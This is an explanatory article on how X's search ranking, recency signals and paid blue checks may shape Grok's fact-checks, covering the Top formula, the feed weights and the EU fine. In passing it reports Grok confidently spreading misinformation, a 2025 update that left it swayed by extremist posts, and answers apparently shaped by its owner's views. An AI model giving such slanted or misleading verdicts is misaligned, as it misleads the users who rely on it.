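# How popularity, recency and paid verification in X search affect Grok's fact-checks

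## How a search ranking can become a trust score

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI. Since March 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) have been able to bring it into a public conversation by tagging its account, @grok, in a post. It replies publicly, usually within seconds. Many people use it as a fact-checker. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X.

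Before it answers, Grok can search X posts for evidence. That search ranks posts mainly by how much people have interacted with them or by how new they are, and X has promised priority to accounts that pay for a subscription. None of these measures whether a post is accurate. They can still act as a trust score, because Grok is likely to use posts near the top of the results as evidence and unlikely to use those far down. The public evidence on whether this happens with Grok, and how strongly, is incomplete.

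*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. In its sample of exchanges from that August to November, 21.7% were fact-checking. A narrower count in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) found more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. One wrong verdict usually does little damage because few people see it. Half of the replies tracked in *Grok in the Wild* had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But a search ranking that biases verdicts would affect a great many of them, and it would probably bias verdicts on any given claim in the same direction.

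### From the question to the verdict

Suppose a post claims that a city has shut its airport, and a reader who doubts it replies "@grok is this true?". In this example, the post about the airport is the "questioned post". Most calls to Grok are made in roughly this way. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 79.8% of the posts calling on the bot were replies in an existing thread.

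The language model behind Grok receives the reader's message and the questioned post. It may already have learned what it needs from the huge body of text it was trained on. It can also search public X posts and the web, and according to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to do so.

xAI's *X Search*, a manual for developers who build Grok into their own software, gives the clearest account of how a search of X then runs. The model writes a query and picks a function. It can search by keyword, with results in Top or Latest order, or run a semantic search, which matches posts by meaning instead of exact words. It can also look up users, or fetch one post together with its parent posts and replies. The model decides how often to use each function, reads the results, and answers. The number of posts fetched is small. One sample run in the manual fetched 19, and a sample usage report lists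 44 after two searches, counting a post twice if both searches returned it. The manual describes the tool that xAI sells to developers, and the @grok account may work somewhat differently.

At the end, the reader gets Grok's verdict, a public answer that the claim is true, false or mixed, or that Grok declines to judge it.

Retrieval fetches posts that match a query, and the posts that reach the model this way are called retrieved posts. Ranking is the order in which the search puts the matches. Engagement means the likes, replies, reposts, quotes, clicks and viewing time a post receives. Top ranks posts by a score built largely on engagement, and Latest puts the newest post first. Although retrieval and ranking are nominally separate, if thousands of posts match and the model receives twenty, the ranking largely determines which posts are retrieved.

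### The implicit credibility weight

A human fact-checker who trusts a court record over a rumour deliberately gives the record more weight. A search ranking can also give some sources more weight than others, even if nobody decided that it should.

The implicit credibility weight is how much a post's engagement, age or badge changes Grok's verdict when the post's content stays the same. Suppose a post denying the airport story goes from 40 likes to 40,000 with its wording unchanged. If Grok used to answer "true" 60 times in 100 and now does so 50 times, the extra likes carry a weight of ten percentage points on that question. This working definition and the breakdown that follows were made for this reference and do not come from xAI or X.

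A post's like count can affect a verdict in three ways. It can determine whether the model receives the post at all (the selection effect). It can determine where the post appears in the list, which matters if the model relies more on what it reads first (the order effect). The model may also receive the count alongside the text and treat 40,000 likes as a sign of reliability (the cue effect). Dates and blue checks can affect a verdict in the same ways.

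Four hypothetical runs can separate the routes. They use the same question and the same pool of matching posts, and each is repeated often enough to give a stable share of "true" answers.

| Run | Posts the model receives | Order of the list | Like counts, dates, badges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Random draw from all matching posts | Shuffled | Hidden |
| B | Top of the ranking | Shuffled | Hidden |
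| C | Top of the ranking | As ranked | Hidden |
| D | Top of the ranking | As ranked | Visible |

The selection effect is the share of "true" answers in run B minus the share in run A. The order effect is C minus B, and the cue effect is D minus C. The three effects add up to D minus A, the total effect of the ranking and its signals, because B and C cancel.

Because the routes can interact, taking the steps in a different order could split the same total differently. For example, visible like counts might sway the model more in a shuffled list, where position carries no information. The table follows the order of events in a real search, which is a decent reason to prefer that order.

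Distinguishing the three effects matters because each needs a different fix. Instructing the model to ignore like counts, or removing them from the search results, would address the cue effect but not the order or selection effects. Shuffling the results would address the order effect. To address selection, xAI would have to change what the search returns or which searches the model runs.

### A worked example

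Suppose 200 posts on X match the airport claim, of which 120 deny it and 80 affirm it. Dramatic news gets more likes than corrections, so 8 of the 10 most-liked posts affirm it. The model reads those ten with the like counts hidden, follows the majority, and answers "true".

It never looked at a like count. Likes settled the verdict all the same, because they settled which ten posts it read.

If the model instead received ten posts drawn at random from the 200, it would receive six denials and four affirmations on average. Affirming posts would hold a majority in about 16% of draws and denials in about 64%, with ties in the remaining 20%. A model that outputs "true" only when it receives an affirming majority would therefore do so 16% of the time in run A and 100% of the time in run B. The selection effect is 84 percentage points, and the order and cue effects are zero. A random draw would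 contain eight or more affirming posts only about 1% of the time, so the ten most-liked posts represent the full 200 very poorly.

Switching the search from Top to Latest can change the answer. If a correction began to spread an hour ago, seven of the ten newest posts might deny the claim. The same model with the same rule would then output "false", even though nothing about the airport has changed and nobody has edited a post.

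The other two routes, order and visible cues, matter when the search results are almost evenly split, as with five posts affirming a claim and five denying it. The model could side with the affirming posts because they appear first and it gives more weight to early entries. It could also side with them because it sees that they have 40,000 likes each while the denials have 900, and treats that difference as a reason to believe them.

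The example is artificial in two ways. First, the model in it decides by counting posts, which language models don't have to do. A capable one might trust a single post that links to the airport's own notice over eight that give no evidence. To the extent that Grok does this, the selection effect shrinks, as long as that post makes it into the list. Second, the example leaves open whether the airport is shut. A majority of 120 to 80 among people posting on X doesn't prove anything, and the most-liked posts might be right. The problem is that the verdict of "true" depended on like counts, which would matter much less if likes were a good guide to accuracy.

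### Why the order of posts may hardly matter

This mechanism may exist in principle but have almost no effect on Grok's fact-checks. Grok can also draw on its training and search the web, so its answer to a question about a vaccine or a nineteenth-century treaty may not depend on X at all. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported from a dashboard of Grok fact-checks that the bot still relies on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, which its creator, Elon Musk, has disparaged. The programmer Simon Willison published a Grok session from July 2025 in which the interface listed 40 web pages behind a one-word answer about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten posts from X might well have a negligible effect alongside 40 web pages.

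A count of pages is weak evidence of influence, though. Willison was looking into that session because Grok seemed to be taking Musk's own opinions into account, regardless of the web pages. The session was also with the Grok chatbot, which may not behave like the account that replies on X.

Other evidence suggests that material on X affects Grok's answers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, users repeatedly asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected the answers. At first, 31% of them said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Then a Community Note, a correction written and rated by users, appeared on the post. Grok began citing the note, and its answers became more accurate, apparently as a result. But X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree find it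 helpful, regardless of its likes or recency, and more news reports about the video may have appeared in the same hours. The case therefore shows that the available evidence matters, but leaves open whether ranking does.

The next month, an update to code upstream of the bot made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts" for 16 hours, including extremist posts, according to an xAI statement preserved on the site *groks instructies*. The company said the fault lay outside the language model, and it removed the code and rebuilt the system. This is fairly strong evidence that the software around the model can give X posts a lot of influence over the bot's replies, but it doesn't show how much influence they have now. An early version of the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand is consistent with this evidence. On a sample of 100 posts, the versions of Grok that developers use agreed with human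 fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, though the study does not show that search caused the difference.

Relying on the web does not guarantee a correct verdict either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published articles on those claims. This problem is separate from the ranking of X posts, and a reader cannot tell from a wrong verdict alone which of the two caused it.

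Grok's answers rarely show which sources influenced them. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used a language model to code the replies to a 10% sample of verification requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Even when Grok names a source, it may not be the one that influenced the answer.

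The weight of the search ranking probably varies with the claim. It is probably close to zero for settled matters with good web coverage. The order of posts can matter most in the first hours of an attack or a disaster, when X has thousands of posts and the web has little. Mantzarlis lists the Bondi Beach attack and the US strikes on Iran among the events about which Grok confidently spread misinformation, though he does not trace those errors to search.

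### The questions to answer, in order

Someone judging the system can ask the questions in the following order, because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

1. How does X's search rank posts, and how much of the Top order comes from engagement?
2. Does a paid blue check move a post up that order, and what does the check establish about the person behind the account?
3. When Grok checks a claim, which searches does it run, how many posts come back, and do like counts, dates and badges reach the model along with the text?
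4. Are popular, recent or paid-for posts more accurate than others? If they are, some weight is justified and the dispute is over its size.
5. With content held fixed, do these signals change the verdict, and by which of the three routes?
6. Do the verdicts that Grok has given in public show such an effect, or do web sources and the model's own knowledge explain them just as well?
7. If the signals count for more than their link with accuracy can justify, how should Grok weight the posts instead?

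## How X search ranks posts

Most public knowledge of how X search works comes from one undated help page, X's *Search Recommendations*, which describes the stages of a search, roughly how many posts remain after each one, and the formula that orders Top results. The page may be out of date. On 21 February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted that his team was "almost done with the full rewrite of legacy Twitter search", according to Social Media Today's *X nears completion of search code rewrite*. He said AI agents had been overloading the old system. The rewrite might keep the formula, change its numbers or replace it.

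### From a query to fifty posts

When someone searches X, a service named search-mixer turns their words into a structured query, checks that the query is valid, detects its language so that it can favour posts in that language, and looks for typing errors. It also interprets operators, which are instructions that narrow a search. X supports about 50 of them, including ones that filter posts by account, date range or minimum level of engagement.

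A second service, search-ranker, then gathers candidates, 440 of them from Earlybird, X's index of posts. This kind of index keeps a list of the posts that contain each word, so the search can look up "airport" and "closed" without going through every post on X. One part of Earlybird holds the last seven to ten days of posts, another holds the full collection, and separate parts are for protected accounts and X Premium.

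The ranking stage works on about 500 posts. X doesn't explain where the other 60 come from, but presumably they come from semantic search and a search through the network of who follows whom, both of which it mentions. Search-ranker attaches data to each post, such as its topic and a health score, which mostly reflects spam and rule-breaking. It removes unhealthy posts and posts by accounts that the searcher has blocked, scores the rest, and returns the 50 highest-scoring posts in order. Search-mixer then removes any posts the searcher isn't allowed to see, such as those from deactivated accounts.

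The published formula applies only to the cut from 500 posts to 50. The earlier cut, from every matching post to 440, may matter more, because a post that misses it never gets a score, however relevant it is. In the airport example, 200 posts matched, so all of them could have received a score. After a major attack, 11,000 posts might match, and Earlybird would pass on 4% of them. X says the candidates depend on the searcher's location and interests, but it gives no rule for choosing among thousands.

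Personalization also makes Grok's searches hard to reproduce. The order of Top results depends partly on whom the searcher follows, so a person who types Grok's query into X may get different posts. X doesn't say whose interests and network apply when a chatbot searches.

### The formula behind Top

For each candidate, X adds up the scores from three machine-learning models:

Top score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

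| Score | Coefficient | Inputs that X lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 1 | A "detailed social score", interaction with the post's photos or video and their popularity, author score, the author's place in the searcher's network, whether the topic is trending, hashtags, post category, "post latency score", search score |
| Health | 0.5 | Spam reports, blocks, breaches of X's rules, spam in the text |
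| Relevance | 0.031 | Match with the query, the post's social score, its age, the author's network, a content score |

The engagement model also assigns a weight to each kind of action. A like, reply, repost or quote has a weight of 1.0, a click on a photo 0.5, and a "long linger", presumably a long pause on the post, 0.1. X does not say what these weights multiply. They could apply to the likes a post has already received, or to the model's estimate of how likely the searcher is to like it. Either way, replies that object have no separate weight, so under the published weights a thousand replies pointing out that a rumour is false count the same as a thousand that agree with it.

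No listed input measures whether a post is accurate. Health comes closest, since it lowers the score of spammers and rule-breakers, but a false post from an account in good standing can still score very well on health. Community Notes are not listed either.

The author score is the only input that might reflect a record of accuracy, but X does not define it. An older code release from X includes a component called tweepcred, which calculates a user's reputation with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. This kind of reputation reflects an account's position in a network, and a well-connected account may still be wrong often. Tweepcred is also only weak evidence of what the author score measures, because X has not said whether it contributes to that score in search.

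### A rumour against a local reporter

Suppose two posts about the airport reach the ranking stage. A viral rumour scores 0.80 for engagement, 0.90 for health and 0.60 for relevance. A local reporter, who is standing outside the terminal and has few followers, scores 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, the totals are:

Rumour: 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.031 × 0.60 = 1.27

Reporter: 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.031 × 0.95 = 0.80

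The rumour scores much higher than the reporter's post. Its higher engagement gives it a 0.50-point lead, which the reporter's higher relevance reduces by only about 0.01. On these scales, even a perfect relevance score adds only 0.031 points.

It is tempting to conclude that engagement counts 32 times as much as relevance, because 1 is about 32 times 0.031. But that holds only if the two scores run over the same range, and X does not publish the ranges. A small coefficient might be there simply because the relevance model puts out large numbers. The same two posts can finish in either order depending on the scales:

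| Assumed scales | Rumour | Reporter | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores from 0 to 1 | 1.27 | 0.80 | Rumour |
| Relevance from 0 to 100, the others from 0 to 1 | 3.11 | 3.72 | Reporter |
| Engagement from 0 to 0.05, the others from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Reporter |

In the second row, each post keeps its relative position on the relevance scale, so the rumour's relevance becomes 60 and the reporter's 95. The two posts swap places once the top of that scale passes about 44. The third row shows what might happen if the engagement score were a predicted probability. Most people who see a post do nothing with it, so the score would be small, and a slight difference in health could outweigh it.

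A score's effect on ranking depends on how much it varies among the candidate posts, as well as on its scale. All the candidates have already matched the query, and search-ranker has removed the unhealthy ones. If the remaining posts have nearly the same health and relevance scores, engagement will decide their order even with a modest coefficient. This is a reason to expect engagement to matter a lot, but nobody outside X can check this without real scores.

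X's own wording and the way it trains its models give firmer evidence that popularity affects ranking. In its *Search result FAQs*, X says it determines relevance from a post's popularity, its keywords and "many other factors", and it describes a popular post as one that many people interact with or share. Giving relevance a high weight would therefore not necessarily exclude popularity, and the relevance model's listed inputs include a social score. X also says it uses data about posts and users to train the ranking model "to optimize user engagements". After each search it collects clicks, likes, replies and reposts for further training, and it retrains a few times a year.

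This evidence doesn't show how much of the order of Top results is due to engagement, but it does establish that the system is meant to predict which results people will click and like. A model trained to do that will use an author's accuracy only as far as accuracy helps predict them.

### From newest first to most engaging

The earliest real-time search on Twitter, now X, showed the newest posts first, according to *Earlybird* (Busch, Gade and colleagues, 2012). People used it to find out what was happening at that moment, and a post usually became searchable within ten seconds. By 2012 the company was adding other signals to the ranking, including what its engineers called resonance, such as the number of retweets, but time was still the dominant signal.

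Twitter then gave popular posts their own search view, "Top Tweets", and made it the default. Search Engine Land's *Move Over Time Sorting* reports that, according to Mike Abbott, Twitter's vice president of engineering at the time, relevance combined the searcher's follower graph, the post's content and its resonance. The change was appealing because a list of all the latest posts about a busy topic is mostly noise.

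Twitter made the larger change in 2016, when it began collecting candidates from a longer period and ordering them with a machine-learned model, according to its blog post *moving tweet search results from reverse chronological order to relevance order*. The company said that the newest posts were often not what searchers wanted and that some people were looking for popular posts to engage with. The search team tuned the model using records of how people had reacted to posts with various attributes. The model learned from these records to predict the probability that a user would engage with a given post, according to Hongkiat's *Twitter search results now to be shown by relevance*.

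Twitter judged the new ranking by similar measures. VentureBeat's *twitter starts showing search results by relevance not reverse chronological order* reported that Twitter claimed more engagement with search results and more time spent on the service in early trials. Social Media Today's *what twitters search changes mean marketers* included a side-by-side example in which posts in the new results had far more likes and retweets than those in the old ones. That is one query, picked to illustrate the point, but the difference is what one would expect from a model trained this way.

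These were sensible goals for a search box that people used to follow a football match or find a joke. Nobody was proposing at the time that a chatbot should read the top results and judge whether a claim was true. Tuning search for these goals gave Twitter no particular reason to check whether the posts that moved up the rankings were more accurate than the posts they displaced.

### Latest, and the age of a post in Top

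Latest still works much as the original search did. Search-mixer sends the query straight to Earlybird, skips the ranking models, and returns matching posts, newest first. X describes Latest as the way to get results not tailored to the searcher. X still removes posts from spam, protected and deactivated accounts, and its safe search mode, which users can switch off, hides potentially sensitive posts in both Top and Latest.

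Likes play no part in Latest unless the query sets a minimum. This makes Latest fairer for a fact-check in some ways, because a reporter with 50 followers gets the same place as a celebrity who posts in the same second. But the newest posts on a busy topic cover a very short time. If 600 posts an hour match a query, the twenty newest go back only two minutes, and a correction from an hour ago is 600 places down. X also doesn't describe any limit on how many places one account can take up in Latest, so anyone who repeats a claim often enough might fill much of the list. The order Grok requests can therefore make a large difference to which posts it retrieves.

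A post's age has a less clear role in Top. X lists age as an input to the relevance score. If all scores run from 0 to 1, relevance adds at most 0.031 to the total and age is only part of that, so being new would hardly help a post through this score. Age might also affect the engagement score, which includes a "post latency score" that X does not define. Latency usually means delay, so this might measure the time since the post went up or how quickly people reacted to it, but it could be something else.

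A post's age could matter most before any scoring, when Earlybird picks the 440 candidates. In the 2012 design, the index searched its lists from newest post to oldest. If it still did so and stopped at 440, a topic with 6,000 matching posts an hour would yield candidates from only about the last four and a half minutes, and Top would show the most engaging of those. This can't be the whole procedure today, because X says older posts can appear first in Top when its algorithm finds them particularly relevant, and the 2016 redesign deliberately widened the period.

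Some preference for newer posts survived that redesign. A Twitter spokesperson said that recency was still a strong signal, according to MarTech's *How Twitter is making its top search results more relevant than recent*. The article describes a test search for "damn daniel video", a clip that had gone viral in February 2016. The results were all from the month of the test and were not in date order, and the original clip was not among them. The same search in May had put a much-liked post from a few days earlier on top, which matched the words of the query but was not the clip. A single query from ten years ago is weak evidence about the present ranking, but it shows how a search can return plenty of posts about a story and miss the original source, which is often the most important post for a fact-check.

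The opposite error is also possible, because an old post keeps its likes. A widely shared video of last year's airport closure could outrank a new post reporting that flights are running normally. The model reading the results would have to take the video's date into account.

### Where the engagement comes from

Only people who see a post can like it, and X decides much of what people see. Suppose 1% of viewers like a rumour and 1% like a reporter's post. If X shows the rumour to 4 million people and the reporter's post to 4,000, the rumour gets 40,000 likes and the reporter's post gets 40. Anyone who treats those counts as the crowd's judgement would conclude that the rumour is a thousand times more convincing, although viewers liked both at the same rate.

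Much of that exposure comes from the For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app. X published code for the feed on 20 January 2026 and updated it on 15 May. The feed combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with, and uses a model called Phoenix, built on Grok's architecture, to rank them all. According to the notes that X (2026) published with the code, Phoenix uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each possible reaction to a new post. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. A higher probability of a like, reply or repost raises the score, and a higher probability of a block, mute or report lowers it.

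The January release left out the weights, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out, so readers could tell that a reply helped a post and a block hurt it, but not by how much. X added them in a much larger release on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

| Predicted reaction | Weight in the For You feed |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 |
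| Repost | 1 |
| Reply or quote | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react in a certain way. On average, a report is less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. X's developers added this correction the next day, because many people had taken the numbers to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

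For example, Phoenix might predict that a viewer has a 4% chance of liking the rumour and the same chance of liking the reporter's post. It might put the chance of a reply at 1% for the rumour and 0.2% for the reporter's post, and the chance of copying the link at 0.2% and 0.05%. On these three reactions, the rumour would score 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.11, and the reporter's post would score 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. The rumour scores nearly three times as high because the viewer is more likely to reply to it and copy its link.

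Penalties can cancel the rumour's lead. A predicted 0.03% chance that the viewer will report it lowers its score by 0.07, enough to bring the two posts level. But the prediction differs by viewer, so people who tend to report such posts will see fewer of them, and people who tend to believe them may see more. The rumour can then collect its likes from a sympathetic audience.

X also adjusts the scores in ways that help less prominent authors. Each further post by the same author keeps less of its score, down to a minimum of a quarter. X can also move a post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, which might help the local reporter. But posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, which makes it harder for an unknown witness to reach strangers.

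The feed also favours new posts. Antipov reports that it drops posts older than 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, blogger JOPR's AI-assisted reading of the same code, says a single cutoff is too simple because the limit depends on where the feed found the post. If either is roughly right, a post gets most of its likes from the feed in its first few days. A careful correction posted on day three, after interest has faded, is at a disadvantage in the feed and so enters Top with a low engagement score.

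### What the released code does and doesn't cover

The weights in the table above are for the feed and differ from those in search. In search, a like and a reply both have a weight of 1.0, while in the feed a reply has ten times the weight of a like. X presents the January and May code as the system behind the For You feed. The August release is 10 to 15 times larger and includes the filters and settings, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* also describes it as code for the For You timeline. X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

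The older release that includes tweepcred covers only the feed and recommended notifications, but it can also be mistaken for the code that ranks search results. In it, X lists search among the products that its algorithm serves, and the code contains the Earlybird index and a simple model for ranking posts from it. Earlybird is included because it supplied about half of the posts in the feed.

Even for the feed, the published code may not match the live system exactly. According to the January documentation, the model was representative of the one in use, apart from some optimisations for scale (PPC Land, 2026). Outside researchers reviewed the August code before its release, but their review alone cannot show that X runs the same code with the same settings.

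Elon Musk promised on 15 July 2026 that X would publish its entire codebase, without exception, once it had finished a security review, and would invite outsiders to check that the live system matched, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a release would have to include the search code, which would show the scales of the three Top scores, what "author score" and "post latency score" mean, and how Earlybird picks its 440 posts.

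## What a paid blue check changes

A blue check beside a name on X usually means the account has a paid subscription. Until 2023, it meant Twitter had confirmed the account holder's identity. A language model might still treat the badge as a sign of reliability. The subscription might also help a post appear in Grok's search results, even if the model's input doesn't include the badge.

### From confirmed identity to subscription

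X's *Legacy Verification policy* required an account to be authentic, notable and active to get the old check. Applicants proved authenticity with a link to an official website that mentioned them and their account, a photo of a government-issued ID, or an official email address. The notability test varied by category. Twitter could ask an elected official, for example, for at least five news articles about them in that role. It refused the check to parody accounts and to accounts that traded in followers.

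This tied a verified account to a real person or organisation, which is useful when a claim depends on who is making it, though it didn't make the account's posts true. If the airport's own verified account had announced a closure, that would have nearly settled the question.

X began winding down its old verification programme on 1 April 2023. The check now shows that the account has an active subscription and meets some eligibility rules. X says the check "does not mean that the account has been ID verified", though subscribers can verify their ID separately. To be eligible, an account needs a display name, a profile photo, a confirmed phone number and some activity in the past 30 days. It must not have changed its name, handle or photo recently, and must show no signs of deception or spam. X's staff review each account before the check appears.

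The badge is also an imperfect record of who pays. Subscribers on X's cheapest tier, Basic, don't get a check, and an account can get one by being affiliated with a paying organisation. Organisations can have a gold check and governments a grey one, so the airport might now have either. The local reporter outside the terminal could once have qualified for a blue check as a journalist. If his account has none today, it probably means only that he hasn't subscribed.

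Many users may not have noticed the change. X did not explain the new meaning on a help page until July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision*. The article also quotes Grok correctly describing the difference between the old check and the new one. Even if Grok can explain the badge when asked about it, it might still give more weight to a post with a badge when asked about something else, such as an airport. Only a test that compares its answers with and without the badge would show whether it does.

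### The European Commission's case against the check

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The fine covered three breaches, which concerned the paid blue check, X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the Commission found the paid check deceived users and exposed them to more scams, including impersonation. The law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but according to the Polish regulator UKE, in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), X broke it by offering a "verification" check that did not confirm the account holder's identity.

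The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) sets out the case under headings that include the misuse of the check's historical meaning, the misuse of visual standards common across the industry, and X's financial incentives. Another heading, "Artificial algorithmic amplification in relation to user perception", suggests that the Commission considered the extra exposure that comes with a check as well as the badge itself, though it does not mention search.

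X argued, among other things, that the law was unclear, that users generally knew the check's new meaning, and that a survey used as evidence proved little. The argument about users' knowledge matters most here, because the check would mislead few people if everyone knew it was for sale. The Commission rejected X's arguments, but its finding concerns human users, and a language model could be misled more or less easily than they are.

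In the European Economic Area, X now calls these accounts "Premium" instead of "verified". On its help page, X otherwise describes the position as "business as usual" and gives the same eligibility rules for everyone. If Grok receives the label with a post, the new word could make a difference, because "Premium", unlike "verified", doesn't imply that somebody checked something.

X is also fighting the decision in court. Its companies and Musk filed three cases on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and alleged "grave procedural errors" (quoted in Newsmax's *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal*, 2026). Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department said on 24 September it had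 applied to support X at the EU's General Court, and that the Commission said the next day it was ready to defend the fine. The case was still pending then.

The dispute over advertising and data has moved faster. In July the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix both (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the blue check, so it doesn't show whether the new wording satisfies the Commission.

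### Priority in search: the promise and the record

In November 2022 Musk promised that subscribers would get "Priority in replies, mentions & search", which he called essential to defeating spam and scams. The company repeated the promise in December, saying the change would come "soon". Telangana Today's *Twitter Blue users now get ‘prioritised rankings in conversations’* (2022) reports that the company then launched "prioritised rankings in conversations", which moved subscribers' replies up.

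Musk's reason has some merit, because a fee makes it expensive to run fake accounts in bulk. On X's current terms, one phone number can apparently serve up to ten accounts, and a subscription with a check starts at $8 a month. Someone who wanted a thousand checked accounts would need at least 100 phone numbers and $8,000 a month. But ten accounts would need only one number and $80 a month, and if X's reviewers didn't spot the connection, one post from each could fill half of a twenty-post search result. The fee also does nothing to stop someone who sincerely believes a false rumour, because that person needs only one account at $8 a month.

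Subscribers still get priority in replies, and more expensive tiers get more of it. X lists "reply prioritization" for Basic, a "larger" one for Premium and the "largest" for Premium+, but doesn't say how large each is. When X launched Basic in 2023 with a "small reply boost", Social Media Today noted that the company had not made clear what "small" meant.

The same page summarises each tier's features without mentioning priority in search. That is weak evidence that X dropped the promise, because the summary doesn't list every feature. X's Premium FAQ is also incomplete. It says that relevance, user interaction and community interests affect an account's visibility, but it doesn't mention subscriptions, even though X sells reply priority and replies near the top of a thread are more visible.

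One hint that payment matters in search itself is that X lists "Post from X Premium" as a separate part of its Earlybird index. X does not explain what this part is for. It might give subscribers' posts an extra chance of becoming candidates for Top, or it might equally exist for a technical reason, since subscribers can write much longer posts and edit them. X also keeps a separate index for protected accounts, so having one is not in itself evidence of promotion.

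If the index does supply extra candidates, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, 11,000 posts matched and 440 became candidates. If X drew all the candidates at random, every post would have a 4% chance. If subscribers wrote 1,100 of the posts, and X randomly drew 340 candidates from all 11,000 and the other 100 from the Premium index, an unpaid post would have a 3% chance and a subscriber's post about 12%.

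Such a quota would not appear in the Top formula. The formula could also favour subscribers directly if its undefined "author score" took account of payment. Both possibilities are guesses. X documents the index but not its use, so that line of the help page does not prove that X kept Musk's promise.

### How payment could help without any priority in search

Suppose two witnesses at the airport post the same photo of a working departures board with the same text, but only one subscribes. The subscriber's post could rank higher in Top even if the search code ignored subscriptions.

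1. X shows the subscriber's post to more people, say 6,000 against 1,000.
2. In each group, 1% of viewers like the post, so the subscriber gets 60 likes and the other witness gets 10.
3. The engagement part of the Top score is higher for the post with 60 likes.
4. Grok searches in Top order and is more likely to retrieve the subscriber's post.

The evidence for the first step is good for replies, where X openly sells priority, and less certain for the feed. The second step is mostly arithmetic, though the extra 5,000 viewers might be less interested and like the post at a lower rate. The third step is the weakest because X does not say how it scores posts. The subscriber gains if X uses the total engagement a post has received, but the two posts tie at 1% if it uses the rate at which viewers react.

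Paid verification might also affect Grok's fact-checks without any search. If xAI's tool for fetching a thread returns replies in the order that users see, paid accounts' objections to a claim would come before those of unpaid accounts. xAI does not say which order the tool uses.

The best-known evidence about the feed is the code that Twitter released on 31 March 2023. Messing (2023) reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that, in that code, a subscription could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the subscription's web page had advertised the priority for replies but not this boost for ordinary posts, which seemed much more significant.

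Narayanan also warned that it would be completely wrong to read a doubled score as doubled reach. A simple case shows why. Suppose a user scrolls far enough to see every post that scores above 0.10:

| Score before the boost | Score after doubling | Effect for this user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | Still not seen |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | Seen, when it otherwise would not have been |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Seen either way, but higher up |

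The same multiplier is decisive for some posts and has no effect on others. Early reactions add to the uncertainty, because a post that reaches a few more interested people early may collect reactions that raise its later scores. A subscriber's gain in reach could therefore be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the post and the user. According to Narayanan, only Twitter could know the average gain, and only if it had run an experiment.

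The multiplier may no longer exist. It belonged to the 2023 ranking system, and in X's 2026 code the feed is built around a new model. Platforms also often change the settings of their ranking formulas. Twitter had already updated its published engagement weights once by the time Narayanan wrote his essay. Many marketing sites still repeat the old numbers. SupaBird's *X Premium vs free*, for example, describes a fourfold "visibility boost" and a twofold "reach multiplier" as fixed features of every subscriber's posts. Those numbers are settings from 2023 that multiplied a post's ranking score, which is not the same as multiplying its audience.

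### Comparing the reach of paid and unpaid accounts

More recent figures come from Buffer, a company that sells tools for scheduling social media posts. Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025) compared 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts between August 2024 and August 2025. About 27% of the accounts had a subscription. The median reach of Premium accounts was around ten times that of regular ones, and it differed a lot between tiers:

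| Account | Starting price per month | Blue check | Priority in replies | Typical views per post (Buffer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | Free | No | None | Under 100 |
| Basic | $3 | No | Some | Slightly above regular |
| Premium | $8 | Yes | Larger | About 600 |
| Premium+ | $40 | Yes | Largest | Over 1,550 |

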